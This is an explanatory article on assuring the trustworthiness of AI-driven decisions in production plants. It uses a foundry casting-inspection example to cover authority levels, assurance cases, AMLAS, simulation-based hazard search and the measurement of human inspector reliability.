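# Trustworthiness assurance for AI-driven decisions in cyber-physical production systems

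## What is a cyber-physical production system, and who decides in it?

A cyber-physical production system (CPPS) is a factory or process plant in which a network links machines, sensors and software, so that the software's decisions change physical production. The software may schedule jobs, correct an oven temperature or pull a suspect part off the line. Qualified people used to make most of these decisions and still make many. When software decides instead, it is now often software that has learned from data rather than software that follows rules an engineer wrote. Trustworthiness assurance is the work of showing, with evidence others can check, that this mixture of people and software does what its owners, workers and customers expect.

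*Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014), the usual starting point for a definition, describes autonomous and cooperative elements that connect with each other as the situation requires, at every level from a single process up to a logistics network. Cardin (2018), in *Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications*, found decision-making missing from that description and added that the connected elements improve decisions in real time, respond to unforeseen conditions and evolve. Connected Everything, a British research network on digital manufacturing, emphasizes feedback, in which physical processes and computations affect each other. A wrong computation in such a plant therefore alters the next part, which in turn alters the next sensor reading.

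Older factories arrange control as a pyramid, with sensors and machines at the bottom, controllers above them and planning software at the top. According to Monostori, a CPPS keeps programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged computers that run machine control programs, close to the process because critical control loops need the highest performance, but its upper levels become more decentralised. Cardin similarly separates functions that need a guaranteed response time from those that do not, which are mostly coordination. He thinks it unreasonable to remove the controllers nearest the sensors in high-speed production. Learned software can therefore sit above a conventional controller and choose the actions that the controller carries out.

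### One decision, from camera to gate

An imaginary foundry line makes 1,000 castings a shift, of which 20 (2%) are defective. At the end of the line, either a qualified inspector or an image classifier must release each part to the customer or hold it back. The classifier is a program that has learned from labelled photographs to tell good castings from bad ones. This step is a decision point, a step in a production workflow at which several next actions are possible and one must follow.

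The decider can err by releasing a defective part (a miss), which costs €500, or by holding a good part (a false alarm), which costs €5. An expert review costs €2 per part, and correct decisions cost nothing further. Releasing every part without review would cost €10,000 a shift (20 misses), and holding every part would cost €4,900 (980 false alarms) and deliver no castings. Having the inspector review every part costs €2,000 plus the cost of the inspector's errors. A classifier that cost nothing to run would save that €2,000, but four more misses per shift than the inspector makes would cancel the saving.

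*A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) splits the behaviour of an autonomous system into perception, deliberation and execution, which fits the casting line well. Perception turns the camera image into a description of the situation, here a score for how likely the part is to be defective. Deliberation turns that description into a plan, here to hold the part. Execution turns the plan into commands, and a PLC swings a gate that sends the casting into the hold bin. Each step can fail. A dirty lens distorts the score, a badly chosen threshold leads to the wrong plan, and a jammed gate releases a defective part even if the classifier or the inspector judged it correctly. The reliability of the decision point therefore depends on more than the classifier's accuracy.

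Other workflows are longer and leave the last step to a person. *STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021) proposes an architecture in which data from factory and business systems feed a demand forecast, a second module explains the forecast, a third recommends an action, and a user decides. The team tried it on real demand data, with recommendations about transporting finished goods. Only an earlier version of the forecasting models had reached production use, and the team had not yet built two of the modules.

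### What is at stake, and how long there is to decide

Production decisions differ in what a wrong choice damages and in how much time there is to decide. A quality error produces a part that fails its requirements, or lets one pass. An availability error leaves a machine or line idle when the plant needs it. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), an international vocabulary standard, defines safety broadly to mean that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The table gives typical cases, with times as rough orders of magnitude.

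| | Up to about a second | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Divert a part on a fast conveyor | Release or hold a casting; correct a setpoint | Release a batch after laboratory tests |
| Availability | Cut power to an overloaded motor | Clear a fault or stop the line | Pick a date for maintenance |
| Safety | Stop a robot when a person enters its cell | Respond to rising pressure in a vessel | Decide whether a worn guard can wait |

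People cannot make many of the decisions in the left-hand column because they cannot react within milliseconds. They can make those in the middle column, though often under a heavy workload. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators in the process industries often receive about 50 alarms an hour and that much of the information they see is irrelevant. The alarm rate comes from a 2001 source, so it may be different today. Operators also often lack information that would help them. For example, someone running a machine that packs chocolate bars may not know what happened in the moulding unit upstream, even though a problem there may have caused a stoppage.

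The rows of the table overlap. *Model-based Trustworthiness Evaluation of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, 2024) points out that a cyberattack on a production process can yield faulty parts that endanger the people who use them. An unintentional error can do the same. If the castings in the foundry example were brake components, a missed defect could injure someone as well as cost €500. The example can express every error in euros because it assumes that the castings are not brake components and it involves no safety function. A safety function is one whose failure could immediately increase the risk of injury, such as the light curtain that stops a press when a hand reaches in.

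### Four levels of authority

Cardin classifies CPPS applications by how people and software divide the decisions. He calls the second-highest of his four levels "automation", although people would normally use that word for the highest.

| Level | Division of authority | At the casting inspection point |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The system only supplies data; the person makes every decision | The inspector studies the camera image and decides on each part |
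| Tool | The person guides the system and makes most decisions | The classifier marks suspect areas and rejects obvious scrap; the inspector decides on the rest |
| Automation | The system makes most decisions and guides the person, who handles adaptation | The classifier decides on most parts; the inspector takes the unusual ones |
| Full | The system makes all necessary decisions; the person supervises | The classifier decides on every part; the inspector watches the results |

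The scheme uses the word "most" to separate the tool level from the automation level, but doesn't give a numerical threshold. It also grades whole applications, although a single plant has many decision points. A foundry could sensibly run its inspection station at the automation level and its furnace at the tool level, so it makes more sense to assign authority separately for each decision point.

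Cardin placed 24 published applications on this scale, all of them aimed at making production more agile. Fourteen were at the tool level, eight at full, and one each at automation and manual. Seven of the eight full applications were laboratory experiments and the eighth was a proof of concept. Only one of the 24 ran in an industrial plant, and there the person made most of the decisions. Cardin suggests that automation is rare because it requires people to trust the system, but this is a guess. His sample is also weak evidence about factories today, since all 24 papers date from before 2019. Newer evidence points the same way. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that the current default is a "human in the loop", who takes part in each decision. Many expected a move towards a "human on the loop", who oversees the system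 without controlling it directly. The interviewees came from several industries, including energy and defence, so their answers reflect general opinion rather than practice in foundries.

Keeping a person in charge settles who has authority over a decision, but not whether the decision is correct. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a formal framework for AI in safety-critical engineering work, makes this distinction. An authorised person may accept a result that the AI produced, or may make the decision personally, with AI output labelled as advice. Either way, the framework requires a recorded act by an identified person, but it does not guarantee that the person is right. It treats whether AI advice improves or degrades human judgement as an empirical question.

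Müller and colleagues cite an old meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms that combined cues by fixed rules were on average 10% more accurate than people who combined them by impression. Those studies concerned predictions about human health and behaviour, so the figure does not carry over to castings. It is more useful to know that people do worst in noisy or overly complex environments, where they miss weak regularities, and in almost entirely predictable ones, where a rule suffices and their attention lapses. An inspector who sees 980 good castings for every 20 bad ones works in an environment close to the second kind. But Müller and colleagues also stress that an algorithm needs appropriate data, and that people can perceive some process states that no sensor measures.

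### Trust, trustworthiness and the words for proof

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. After a quiet month, the inspector may trust the classifier completely, even though it may miss a kind of crack that did not occur that month. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", wording that came from an advisory group of JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology standards.

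Not everyone has adopted the ISO definition. Putzer and Wozniak wrote in 2020 that the term had no generally accepted definition, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) still found no unified one three years after the standard appeared. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023), which deals with visual inspection, applies the ISO wording to AI-driven industrial systems. The definition suits a factory because a plant can produce the two things it requires, stated expectations and a way to check them. For example, a limit on missed defects per shift, measured over a stated number of shifts, meets both requirements, while "the classifier finds most defects" is too vague to meet either.

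The standard defines trustworthiness by accuracy, reliability, safety, security, transparency and a dozen or so other characteristics, rather than by a single score. Which ones apply depends on the context. Some conflict with each other. Putzer and Wozniak give security and usability as a traditional example, and the casting line has a simpler one, since a stricter threshold catches more defects but also holds back more good parts.

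Four words for proof are easy to confuse. Electropedia's *verification* entry, from the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a confirmation, through objective evidence, that an item fulfils its specified requirements. Electropedia's *validation* entry, in a version the IEC marks as obsolete, ties the confirmation to the requirements of a specific intended use, under real or simulated conditions. Suppose the foundry's specification lists surface cracks, and the classifier finds them at the required rate. Verification succeeds. If customers also reject parts for pores that the specification forgot, validation fails. The range of products, materials, machines and conditions for which validation has succeeded is the software's operating domain. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else again, a check on spare data while they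 are still tuning a model.)

Assurance is broader than verification and validation. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) centres on the assurance case, which states claims about a system and supports them with argument and evidence. Verification and validation results are part of that evidence. Certification is a formal statement by a certification body that a product, process or organisation conforms to stated requirements, and it covers only those requirements. A foundry could hold a certificate for its quality management and have no evidence about its classifier.

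### Which attributes researchers examine

Two literature studies by the same Swedish group show where research effort on autonomous CPPS (production systems with AI built in) has gone. For the 2024 mapping study, Zahid and colleagues began with 959 publications and kept 44, published up to June 2022, that evaluate trustworthiness using models of the system, such as fault trees or Petri nets (diagrams of states and the transitions between them). Safety came first at 19%, followed by security in general at 18% and reliability at about 10.5%. Security overtakes safety if confidentiality, integrity and availability are counted as part of it. Maintainability, scalability and performability (how well a system performs when things go wrong) received the least attention, and measures of resilience as a whole were also rare. Zahid and colleagues deliberately left out ethical and legal aspects.

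Some of this pattern probably comes from the search. The query required one of the words trust, dependability, resilience, security or safety. The database search would have missed a paper on the maintainability of factory software that used none of them, although the team also followed citations. The study defines "availability" as authorised access to data, so it has no separate category for machine uptime, which is what a plant manager means by the word. A few of the 44 papers have little to do with factories, including one on attacks against marine transport and another on sensor buoys in offshore oil production.

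Most techniques covered only a single component or layer and left out risks in the rest of the system. Most also identified risks without analysing them. None ran continuously or automatically, which makes them poorly suited to a classifier that has to judge 1,000 parts every shift.

The companion survey, *Trustworthiness-Related Risks in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems* by Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, covers the literature from 2010 to January 2023 and draws on 46 of 972 articles. It sorts the reported weaknesses into platform (36.8%), network (32.8%) and management (30.2%), which are categories from computer security. The survey found very little research on the AI component itself and very few studies of systems with a human in the loop. An inspection point that an inspector and a classifier share has both an AI component and a human in the loop. More recent work may have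 narrowed the gap, but *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (2026) still describes research on data as divided. According to the paper, earlier reviews treat data quality in industrial systems, data quality for machine learning and human trust in AI separately, and none of them follows a data problem from collection through training to its effect in operation.

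## What must be shown before software may decide?

No instrument measures whether a classifier "can be trusted", so before the foundry lets its classifier release castings, it has to replace that question with claims that a measurement could refute. Hazard and risk analysis is the usual way to derive them. The analysis starts from an outcome to avoid, traces the events that lead to it, and estimates how likely and how harmful it is. Engineers then set a limit on the risk and work out what each part of the system, including people, must achieve to stay within it.

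### From a hazard to a limit

At the casting line, the outcome to avoid is a defective part reaching the customer. This happens only if the foundry casts a defective part, the decider releases it, and nobody further down the line notices. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires this kind of tracing for learned components in safety-critical systems. The analysis must identify the specific output failures that contribute to a hazard. For the classifier, that failure is a low defect score for a defective casting. A high score for a good casting has different consequences, which cost much less.

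Suppose the foundry and its customer agree on an average of no more than two escaped defects per shift, measured over 50 shifts. In that time the line makes 50,000 castings, about 1,000 of them defective, and no more than 100 may escape, so the deciders must catch at least 90% of the defects. The misses would then cost at most €1,000 a shift on average, compared with €10,000 if nobody inspected.

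Hawkins and colleagues say such a limit can come from the existing system's performance, existing standards, or the judgement of people who know the setting. The foundry may not know how many defects its inspector has missed, because customers may not report every bad part. That could make it hard to base the limit on the inspector's record, even though this seems the natural choice.

The foundry also needs a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that held every casting would meet the limit on misses without separating good castings from defective ones. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a component can meet a single measure and still behave in ways nobody intended.

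The analysis may even show that learned software is the wrong remedy. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) summarises the order of preference in ISO 12100, the international standard for risk assessment of machinery. Engineers should remove a hazard by design if they can, then add technical protection, and leave only the remaining risk to warnings and instructions. The paper adds a similar test for learned models. A developer should show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and that measures such as plausibility checks reduce the consequences of a wrong output as far as is reasonably practicable. If a pressure test with a fixed threshold could find the cracks in the foundry's parts, for example, there would be little reason to consider a neural network.

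### What an assurance case contains

Engineers who write conventional safety software work largely from tables. They assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that limit how often it may fail dangerously, and look up the development measures that the standard lists for that grade. Adler and Klaes doubt that anyone can simply add a table for learned software. The standards don't state how effective the existing measures are, so there is no benchmark for new ones. Learned models also fail far more often than the strictest grade allows, which is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. On common classification tasks, they get between one input in ten and one in a thousand wrong. The casting line can tolerate one missed defect in ten because it involves no safety function, but its engineers have no table to follow either.

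Adler and Klaes therefore propose that developers argue each case individually, in an assurance case. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard for such cases, this is an auditable document containing a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and assumptions behind the argument. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, here that no more than two defects escape per shift. The context limits the claim to, for example, one alloy, one camera and one product. The argument gives the reasons why smaller claims together establish the top-level claim, and the evidence consists of records that directly support the smallest claims.

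The same two researchers give an example in an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. A product is safe only if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. Each premise becomes a new claim until the chain reaches one that a document or test result can support. Some steps hold only under an assumption, such as an experienced user, and whoever writes the case has to state that assumption.

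### The case for the casting line

The foundry's top claim applies whether the inspector or the classifier decides, so it has to cover both, the handover between them and the periods when the classifier is out of service. The claim needs five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | A failure it must rule out | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector meets the limit | Attention lapses after hundreds of good castings | The inspector misses more than one in ten of the defects that reach the inspection bench |
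| The classifier meets the limit in its operating domain | The training photographs lacked one kind of crack | The classifier misses more than one in ten defects among castings of the validated kind |
| The choice between them is sound | Castings go to the decider who judges them worse | One decider exceeds the limit on the castings that the rule assigns, despite passing on the ordinary mix |
| The fallback works | The camera fails and the gate stays in the release position | A casting passes unjudged when engineers unplug the camera |
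| The evidence stays valid | A new alloy changes how cracks look | A later check finds more misses than the original test predicted |

A little arithmetic shows why these sub-claims support the top claim. Let D be the number of defective castings per shift that take a given route, and m the share of them that get through. The average number of escapes per shift is then

D(inspector) × m(inspector) + D(classifier) × m(classifier) + D(fallback) × m(fallback),

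where the three values of D add up to 20. If no value of m exceeds 10%, no more than two defects escape on average, however the line divides the castings. A fallback that holds every part has an m of zero, at the price of many false alarms.

Each m has to describe the castings that actually take that route. For example, the inspector and the classifier might each miss one defect in 20 when the foundry tests them on the ordinary mix. The foundry then sends the inspector only the castings that the classifier finds doubtful, and these contain 8 of the 20 defects. If doubtful castings are hard for people too, the inspector might miss three of the eight. The line would then exceed its limit even though both had passed their tests, so the choice between them needs its own sub-claim.

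The five sub-claims together don't guarantee the top claim. If a problem in the furnace doubled the number of defective castings to 40, deciders that still caught 90% would let four through. A jammed gate would also let defects through. The case therefore has to state two assumptions, that about 2% of castings are defective and that the gate carries out each decision, and someone has to check both.

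### AMLAS, from requirement to running software

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of the assurance case that covers the learned component. It deals mainly with software trained on labelled examples before it goes into service, such as the casting classifier. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it for safety, but its steps suit a quality limit equally well.

| Stage | What engineers do | At the casting line |
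|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and give the component its share of the requirements | The classifier must flag any casting that the customer would reject |
| 2. Requirements | Translate that share into measurable properties of the model | It misses at most 10% of each type of defect, in any lighting that occurs on the line |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Photographs from this camera cover every product and defect type and carry reliable labels |
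| 4. Learning | Create a model and test it during development | Developers train on one set of photographs and compare versions on another |
| 5. Verification | Check the model against the stage 2 requirements | Testers count misses on a third set, kept out of development |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the whole component | The classifier runs on the line's own computer, with the real camera, conveyor and gate |

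At every stage, the engineers also fill in a reusable argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram claims and evidence. A failure in a late stage can send them back to an early one. For example, if they find during verification that the classifier misses cracks in dim light, they may have to collect more photographs, train a new model or reconsider the requirement.

Scoping includes the people who check the component's output or take over when it fails, because they can reduce what the component itself must achieve. Hawkins and colleagues want the requirements to reflect both this help and its weaknesses, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer suggests. Before relaxing the classifier's limit because an inspector watches the screen, the foundry would need to know how often the inspector overrules a wrong "good".

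The second stage is probably the hardest, because human experts rely on unwritten standards, such as an experienced inspector's knowledge of which scratches matter. A learned model needs those standards in measurable form. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between people's intentions and the written specification the "semantic gap". In their driving example, the need to identify pedestrians at a crossing becomes a rule that the box the software draws around each person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Domain experts then review whether a model that obeyed the rule would be safe, or engineers test the rule in a simulator.

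Flawed data can undermine a model that otherwise seems excellent. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. They therefore want requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. Labels matter as much as images, and they cite a study of retinal diagnosis in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label together instead of by majority vote. If the foundry's labels come from its inspectors, castings with a defect that inspectors routinely overlook will be labelled good, and the classifier will learn to overlook that defect too.

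*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that recognises pedestrians for the emergency brake of a simulated car, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. That is a lot of documentation for a casting line, and it would fully support only one of the five sub-claims. AMLAS assumes that the requirements from the wider system are correct and, as the article for KAN points out, doesn't define "sufficiently safe", so the foundry has to take its limit of two escapes from a source outside AMLAS.

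### Searching for the conditions that break a claim

A list of dangers drawn up at a desk will miss some. Research teams in Innsbruck and Bolzano, with partners in Trento, have developed a way to search for dangers in robots that share a workspace with people and rely on learned software to see. Their example is a robot arm that learns from a human operator's demonstrations how to sort objects from a conveyor belt into buckets.

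The search begins with a risk model. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) builds one on an existing modelling language called RiskML. In this model, a situation, such as close interaction between operator and robot, can lead to an event, such as insufficient distance between them. The event harms a goal, such as avoiding contact. Indicators show that the situation exists, for instance that person and robot are both in the shared space. The paper adds domain features, which are measurable properties of the surroundings that affect what the learned component perceives, such as brightness or the person's speed. In the paper's example, that speed varies from 0 to 2 metres per second.

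The search varies domain features, such as the lighting or the belt speed in a simulator, because these changes give images that could occur in a factory. Changing individual pixels in a camera image until the software failed might produce a picture that no factory could. The first paper only outlined this procedure. The follow-up, *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021), describes a prototype that runs a situation many times in a robot simulator. An optimisation method chooses the conditions for each new run, searching for those that bring the person and the robot closest together.

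The search found a hazard when the belt speed rose from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm moved faster to keep up, and a faster arm needs a larger safety zone. Meanwhile, the operator's left hand was very close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera. A designer who checked the belt, the arm and the camera separately could easily have missed the combination.

Adigun and colleagues then label each simulated run as compliant or not and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the two groups. In their example, runs in very dark scenes (below 100 lux) nearly always broke the rule. Engineers can then guarantee enough light or retrain the model on the kinds of scene in which it failed. At the casting line, the questions might concern lighting, conveyor speed and oil on the part's surface, and the resulting tree would help engineers set the limits of the classifier's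 operating domain.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. The team demonstrated it in simulation, reported no trial in a plant, and left a comparison with plain random sampling to future work. The likelihoods from the decision tree also need careful interpretation. The search steers towards violations, so it finds more of them than would occur in normal operation, and its failure rate will overstate the factory's unless someone corrects for the steering.

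### Where published safety cases fall short

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) reviews 112 studies on safety cases, which are assurance cases whose top claim is about safety. Many of the cases claim that a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how good the baseline is. Many don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most 10% of the studies connect the claims to monitoring during operation.

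The assurance case for the casting line avoids the baseline problem by holding the inspector and the classifier to the same numerical standard, and its fifth sub-claim requires monitoring. The quality of the evidence depends on how carefully the foundry keeps records. An entry such as "test passed" is weak evidence unless it records who ran the test, on which castings and with which software version.

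Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates as a remedy and try one on a government office that evaluates tenders. Two people used to score each tender independently, and a pilot system replaced one of them with a language model. Since nobody knows the correct score of a tender, they claim only that a person and the model together do no worse than two people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and the human-model pair in 2.8%; the acceptance threshold was 5%. They conclude that the office can safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

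That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender out of 200, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The foundry should not copy this approach, because it can X-ray a casting or cut it open to find out whether the decision was right.

### Objections to assurance cases

Adler and Klaes, who discussed their proposal with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, concede that a checklist takes less reasoning than an assurance case and can be faster and cheaper. Few people know both safety engineering and data science, and in 2022 manufacturers had almost completely neglected assurance cases in practice. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, expect reusable tools and methods to recover their cost in the long run, but think that small companies may struggle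 to set them up. A foundry with one inspection point could reasonably write its five sub-claims on a few pages and put its effort into the tests.

A more serious problem is that a foundry that has paid for the camera and the software has a strong incentive to write a case that ends in approval, and the format does nothing to prevent this. Lee and colleagues see a particular danger of confirmation bias when engineers reason from a failure back to its cause. An engineer might blame missed cracks on a dirty lens, clean it, see no misses for a week and close the matter, even though that week's castings may have had fewer cracks. Lee and colleagues' template for such arguments lists competing explanations and the data that would distinguish them.

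The foundry can extend this into a general rule by fixing the limit and the test plan before anyone sees results, logging every objection with its answer, and letting someone outside the project decide whether the answer is good enough. Locherer and colleagues want an assessor to examine claims, arguments and evidence separately and spot weaknesses easily. They also suggest that assessors test with data the developer has never seen, because a learned model can memorise a fixed test catalogue. The customer's quality engineer could do this by bringing a tray of castings. Such a review has limits, since suppliers may hide how their software works to protect trade secrets, and Adler and Klaes accept that this conflicts with safety. None of these proposals includes a measurement of how many more faults an outside reviewer finds.

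Assumptions are dangerous mainly when nobody has noticed them. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat and therefore depends on what the workers wear. Writing such conditions down lets others question them, but it cannot help with a condition that no one thought of. For those conditions, Adler and Klaes, like Locherer and colleagues, recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements in operation that show whether a claim still holds. Locherer and colleagues describe a person detector that raises an alarm after missing someone in five successive frames. An indicator attached to the top claim, such as a count of escaped defects, catches problems even when their cause was unforeseen, because the count rises whatever the cause. However, it does so only after some defects have escaped, which is tolerable when each one costs €500 but might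 not be if the castings were brake parts.

The objection with the weakest reply is that no one has an accepted way to calculate how confident an assessor should be in a whole argument. Adler and Klaes cite a study that found "no plausible justification" for relying on the existing techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Part of the difficulty is that the answer depends on how the sub-claims are linked. Suppose each of the five had a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true would be about 77% if they were independent, but could be anywhere from 75% to 95% if they were linked. They are linked, since the same mislabelled photographs could spoil the tests of both the inspector and the classifier. The 95% would also be partly a matter of judgement.

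The article for KAN describes a partial answer that uses two separate arguments. The first shows that the developer has reduced the risk as far as practicable, and the second gives numerical evidence that the reduction is enough. Keeping them separate makes it harder to accept a system because of careful development alone or one lucky test. Two competent assessors could still disagree about the same case, so the foundry and its customer should agree in advance on who makes the final decision.

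## How is a human expert shown to be reliable?

The first sub-claim in the foundry's case is that the inspector misses no more than one defect in ten. Like the claim about the classifier, it needs evidence, even when the inspector is experienced. Voelker (2016), in *Quantitative surface inspection methods for metal castings*, reports that inspectors' verdicts often vary more than the casting process does. One reason is that the standards describe surfaces qualitatively. Under ASTM A802, the most widely used standard in the US steel casting industry, an inspector compares the casting with plastic replicas of real surfaces. The replicas show nine kinds of feature, such as gas porosity, at up to four levels of severity. Customers and foundries often disagree about what is acceptable, and so do individual inspectors.

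Years of experience are a weaker sign of reliability than one might expect. In *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, 50 people judged aircraft engine blades, and only the cleanliness of the blades and the type of defect significantly affected their accuracy. Expertise, previous inspection experience and years of work did not, although a sample of 50 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* describes seven studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners. No test or group of tests, including those of eyesight, spatial reasoning and general intelligence, explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy.

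Peters, Stone and colleagues are more optimistic in *Better Than Hit or Miss*. They found that people in the metalcasting trade who matched pictures quickly and accurately also made better decisions in a computerised inspection task. A picture-matching test may help a foundry choose trainees, but only a record of the inspector's decisions on real castings can support the sub-claim.

### From training records to blind trials

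A training record shows which courses the inspector completed and which examinations they passed. Companies need such records, but the records can be misleading. EPRI, a research institute of the electric power industry, found evidence that certified staff may lack adequate training in nondestructive testing (X-rays, ultrasound and other methods that leave the part intact). It recommends training and examinations that focus on performance.

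The usual performance test is an attribute agreement analysis, in which inspectors give a verdict, such as good or bad, instead of a measurement. *Analysis Procedure of Inspection Errors Based on MSA Attribute Study Data Set* (Knop, 2020) describes the version in the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) manual. Three inspectors each judge about 50 parts three times, and the organiser knows the correct verdict for every part. The results show whether each inspector repeats their verdicts (repeatability), whether the inspectors agree with each other (reproducibility) and whether they are right. AIAG accepts an inspector who misses at most 2% of defects and rejects at most 5% of good parts. It considers an inspector unacceptable if they miss more than 5% of defects or reject more than 10% of good parts. According to Golinska (2023), this kind of analysis is part of the procedure for approving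 new parts in the car industry.

The manual's sample data, which Knop reprints, show how much the result depends on the choice of parts. Of the 50 parts, 16 are defective. Two inspectors miss defects 6% of the time and the third 12.5%, so all three fail. But every miss falls on one of the same five parts, which were probably borderline cases. Without those five, all three inspectors would have caught every defect. Sixteen is also a small number of defective parts, so an inspector who really misses 10% of defects has nearly a one-in-five chance of catching them all in a single round.

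Inspectors in such a study also know they are being tested, and about a third of the parts they see are defective, compared with one in 50 on the casting line. A blind trial is closer to normal work. The foundry slips castings with known defects into the usual flow, a few at a time, without telling the inspector, and retrieves them before shipment. The trials should cover the end of a long session as well as the start, since See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection. Even with 200 defective castings, an estimated miss rate of 10% would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

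Suppose repeated blind trials show that the foundry's inspector misses 10% of defective castings and raises false alarms on 2% of good ones. On an average shift, the inspector releases 2 of the 20 defective castings and holds about 20 of the 980 good ones, so more than half of the 38 castings in the hold bin are good. The misses cost €1,000, the false alarms about €100 and the reviews €2,000, for a total of about €3,100. The inspector meets the foundry's limit with no margin, and by chance alone would let more than 100 defects escape in nearly half of all 50-shift periods. The inspector would not meet AIAG's stricter limit for misses.

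### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When nobody knows the correct verdicts, a foundry can still compare its inspectors with each other. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when defects are rare. As Quality Magazine points out, if 95% of parts are good, an inspector who calls everything good will be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

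κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of parts on which two inspectors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own totals of "good" and "bad" verdicts but assigned them to parts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If a second inspector with the same error rates as the first judged the same 1,000 castings, and the two erred independently, the results would on average be as follows.

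| | Second inspector holds | Second inspector releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector holds | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| First inspector releases | 21 | 941 | 962 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

The two inspectors agree on 958 castings, so p_o is 0.958. Chance agreement is 0.038² + 0.962², or about 0.9269. Kappa is therefore 0.0311 / 0.0731, or about 0.43. On the scale that the AIAG manual adopts, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or above are excellent. The low kappa reflects real disagreement, because both inspectors held only 17 of the 59 castings that at least one of them held.

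Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common defects are. If half the castings in the test were defective, the same two inspectors would agree on only 89% of all the castings, but their kappa would rise to 0.78. A foundry could therefore improve its inspectors' grade by choosing different castings for the test. Knop mentions an alternative index, Gwet's AC1, but for the table above it is about 0.95, almost the same as raw agreement. It is safer to report misses and false alarms separately wherever someone can establish which parts are defective, and to state the share of defective parts alongside any kappa.

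Inspectors can also agree and be wrong. PharmTech (2010) describes a group of inspectors who checked vials for spots without a reference standard. When one of them mentioned seeing more spots than usual, the others began to find more too, until the group was rejecting over 20% of the vials. Some of the spots were so small that supervisors could not see them. Kappa cannot detect a shift in standards that all the inspectors share.

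### Error rates in industrial inspection

Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a large experiment by Sandia National Laboratories in the US nuclear weapons industry. Schoonard, Gould and Miller had earlier run an experiment on computer chips at IBM. Stallard, MacKenzie and Peters (2018) used a model to calculate error rates for castings in *A probabilistic model to estimate visual inspection error for metalcastings*.

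| | Inspectors and parts | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | 82 inspectors, each judging 140 parts for eight types of defect | 15% | 35% |
| Schoonard and colleagues | Inspectors at one of many successive stages of chip inspection | 23% | 2% |
| Stallard and colleagues | Model of a foundry, overall estimate | 40% | 35% |
| Stallard and colleagues | Same model, best case | 30% | 18% |

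The Sandia result is the most informative because the participants did this kind of work for a living. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) called for people with at least a year of inspection experience, who first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. They then judged 100 small foil tabs, followed by 40 that an earlier inspector had been less sure about. In preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. An average miss rate can therefore hide a type of defect that inspectors rarely find.

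The first two rows also show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. The Sandia inspectors missed fewer defects than the IBM inspectors, apparently by rejecting more doubtful parts. But a shift at the casting line would cost about €5,200 at the Sandia rates, compared with €4,400 at the IBM rates. See considers the high false-alarm rate unusual, and See and colleagues report that misses are normally much more common than false alarms. They put the typical error rate at 20% to 30%, but this figure comes from a 1975 source. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* gives a wider range for machined products, reporting that people find between 50% and 80% of the defective ones.

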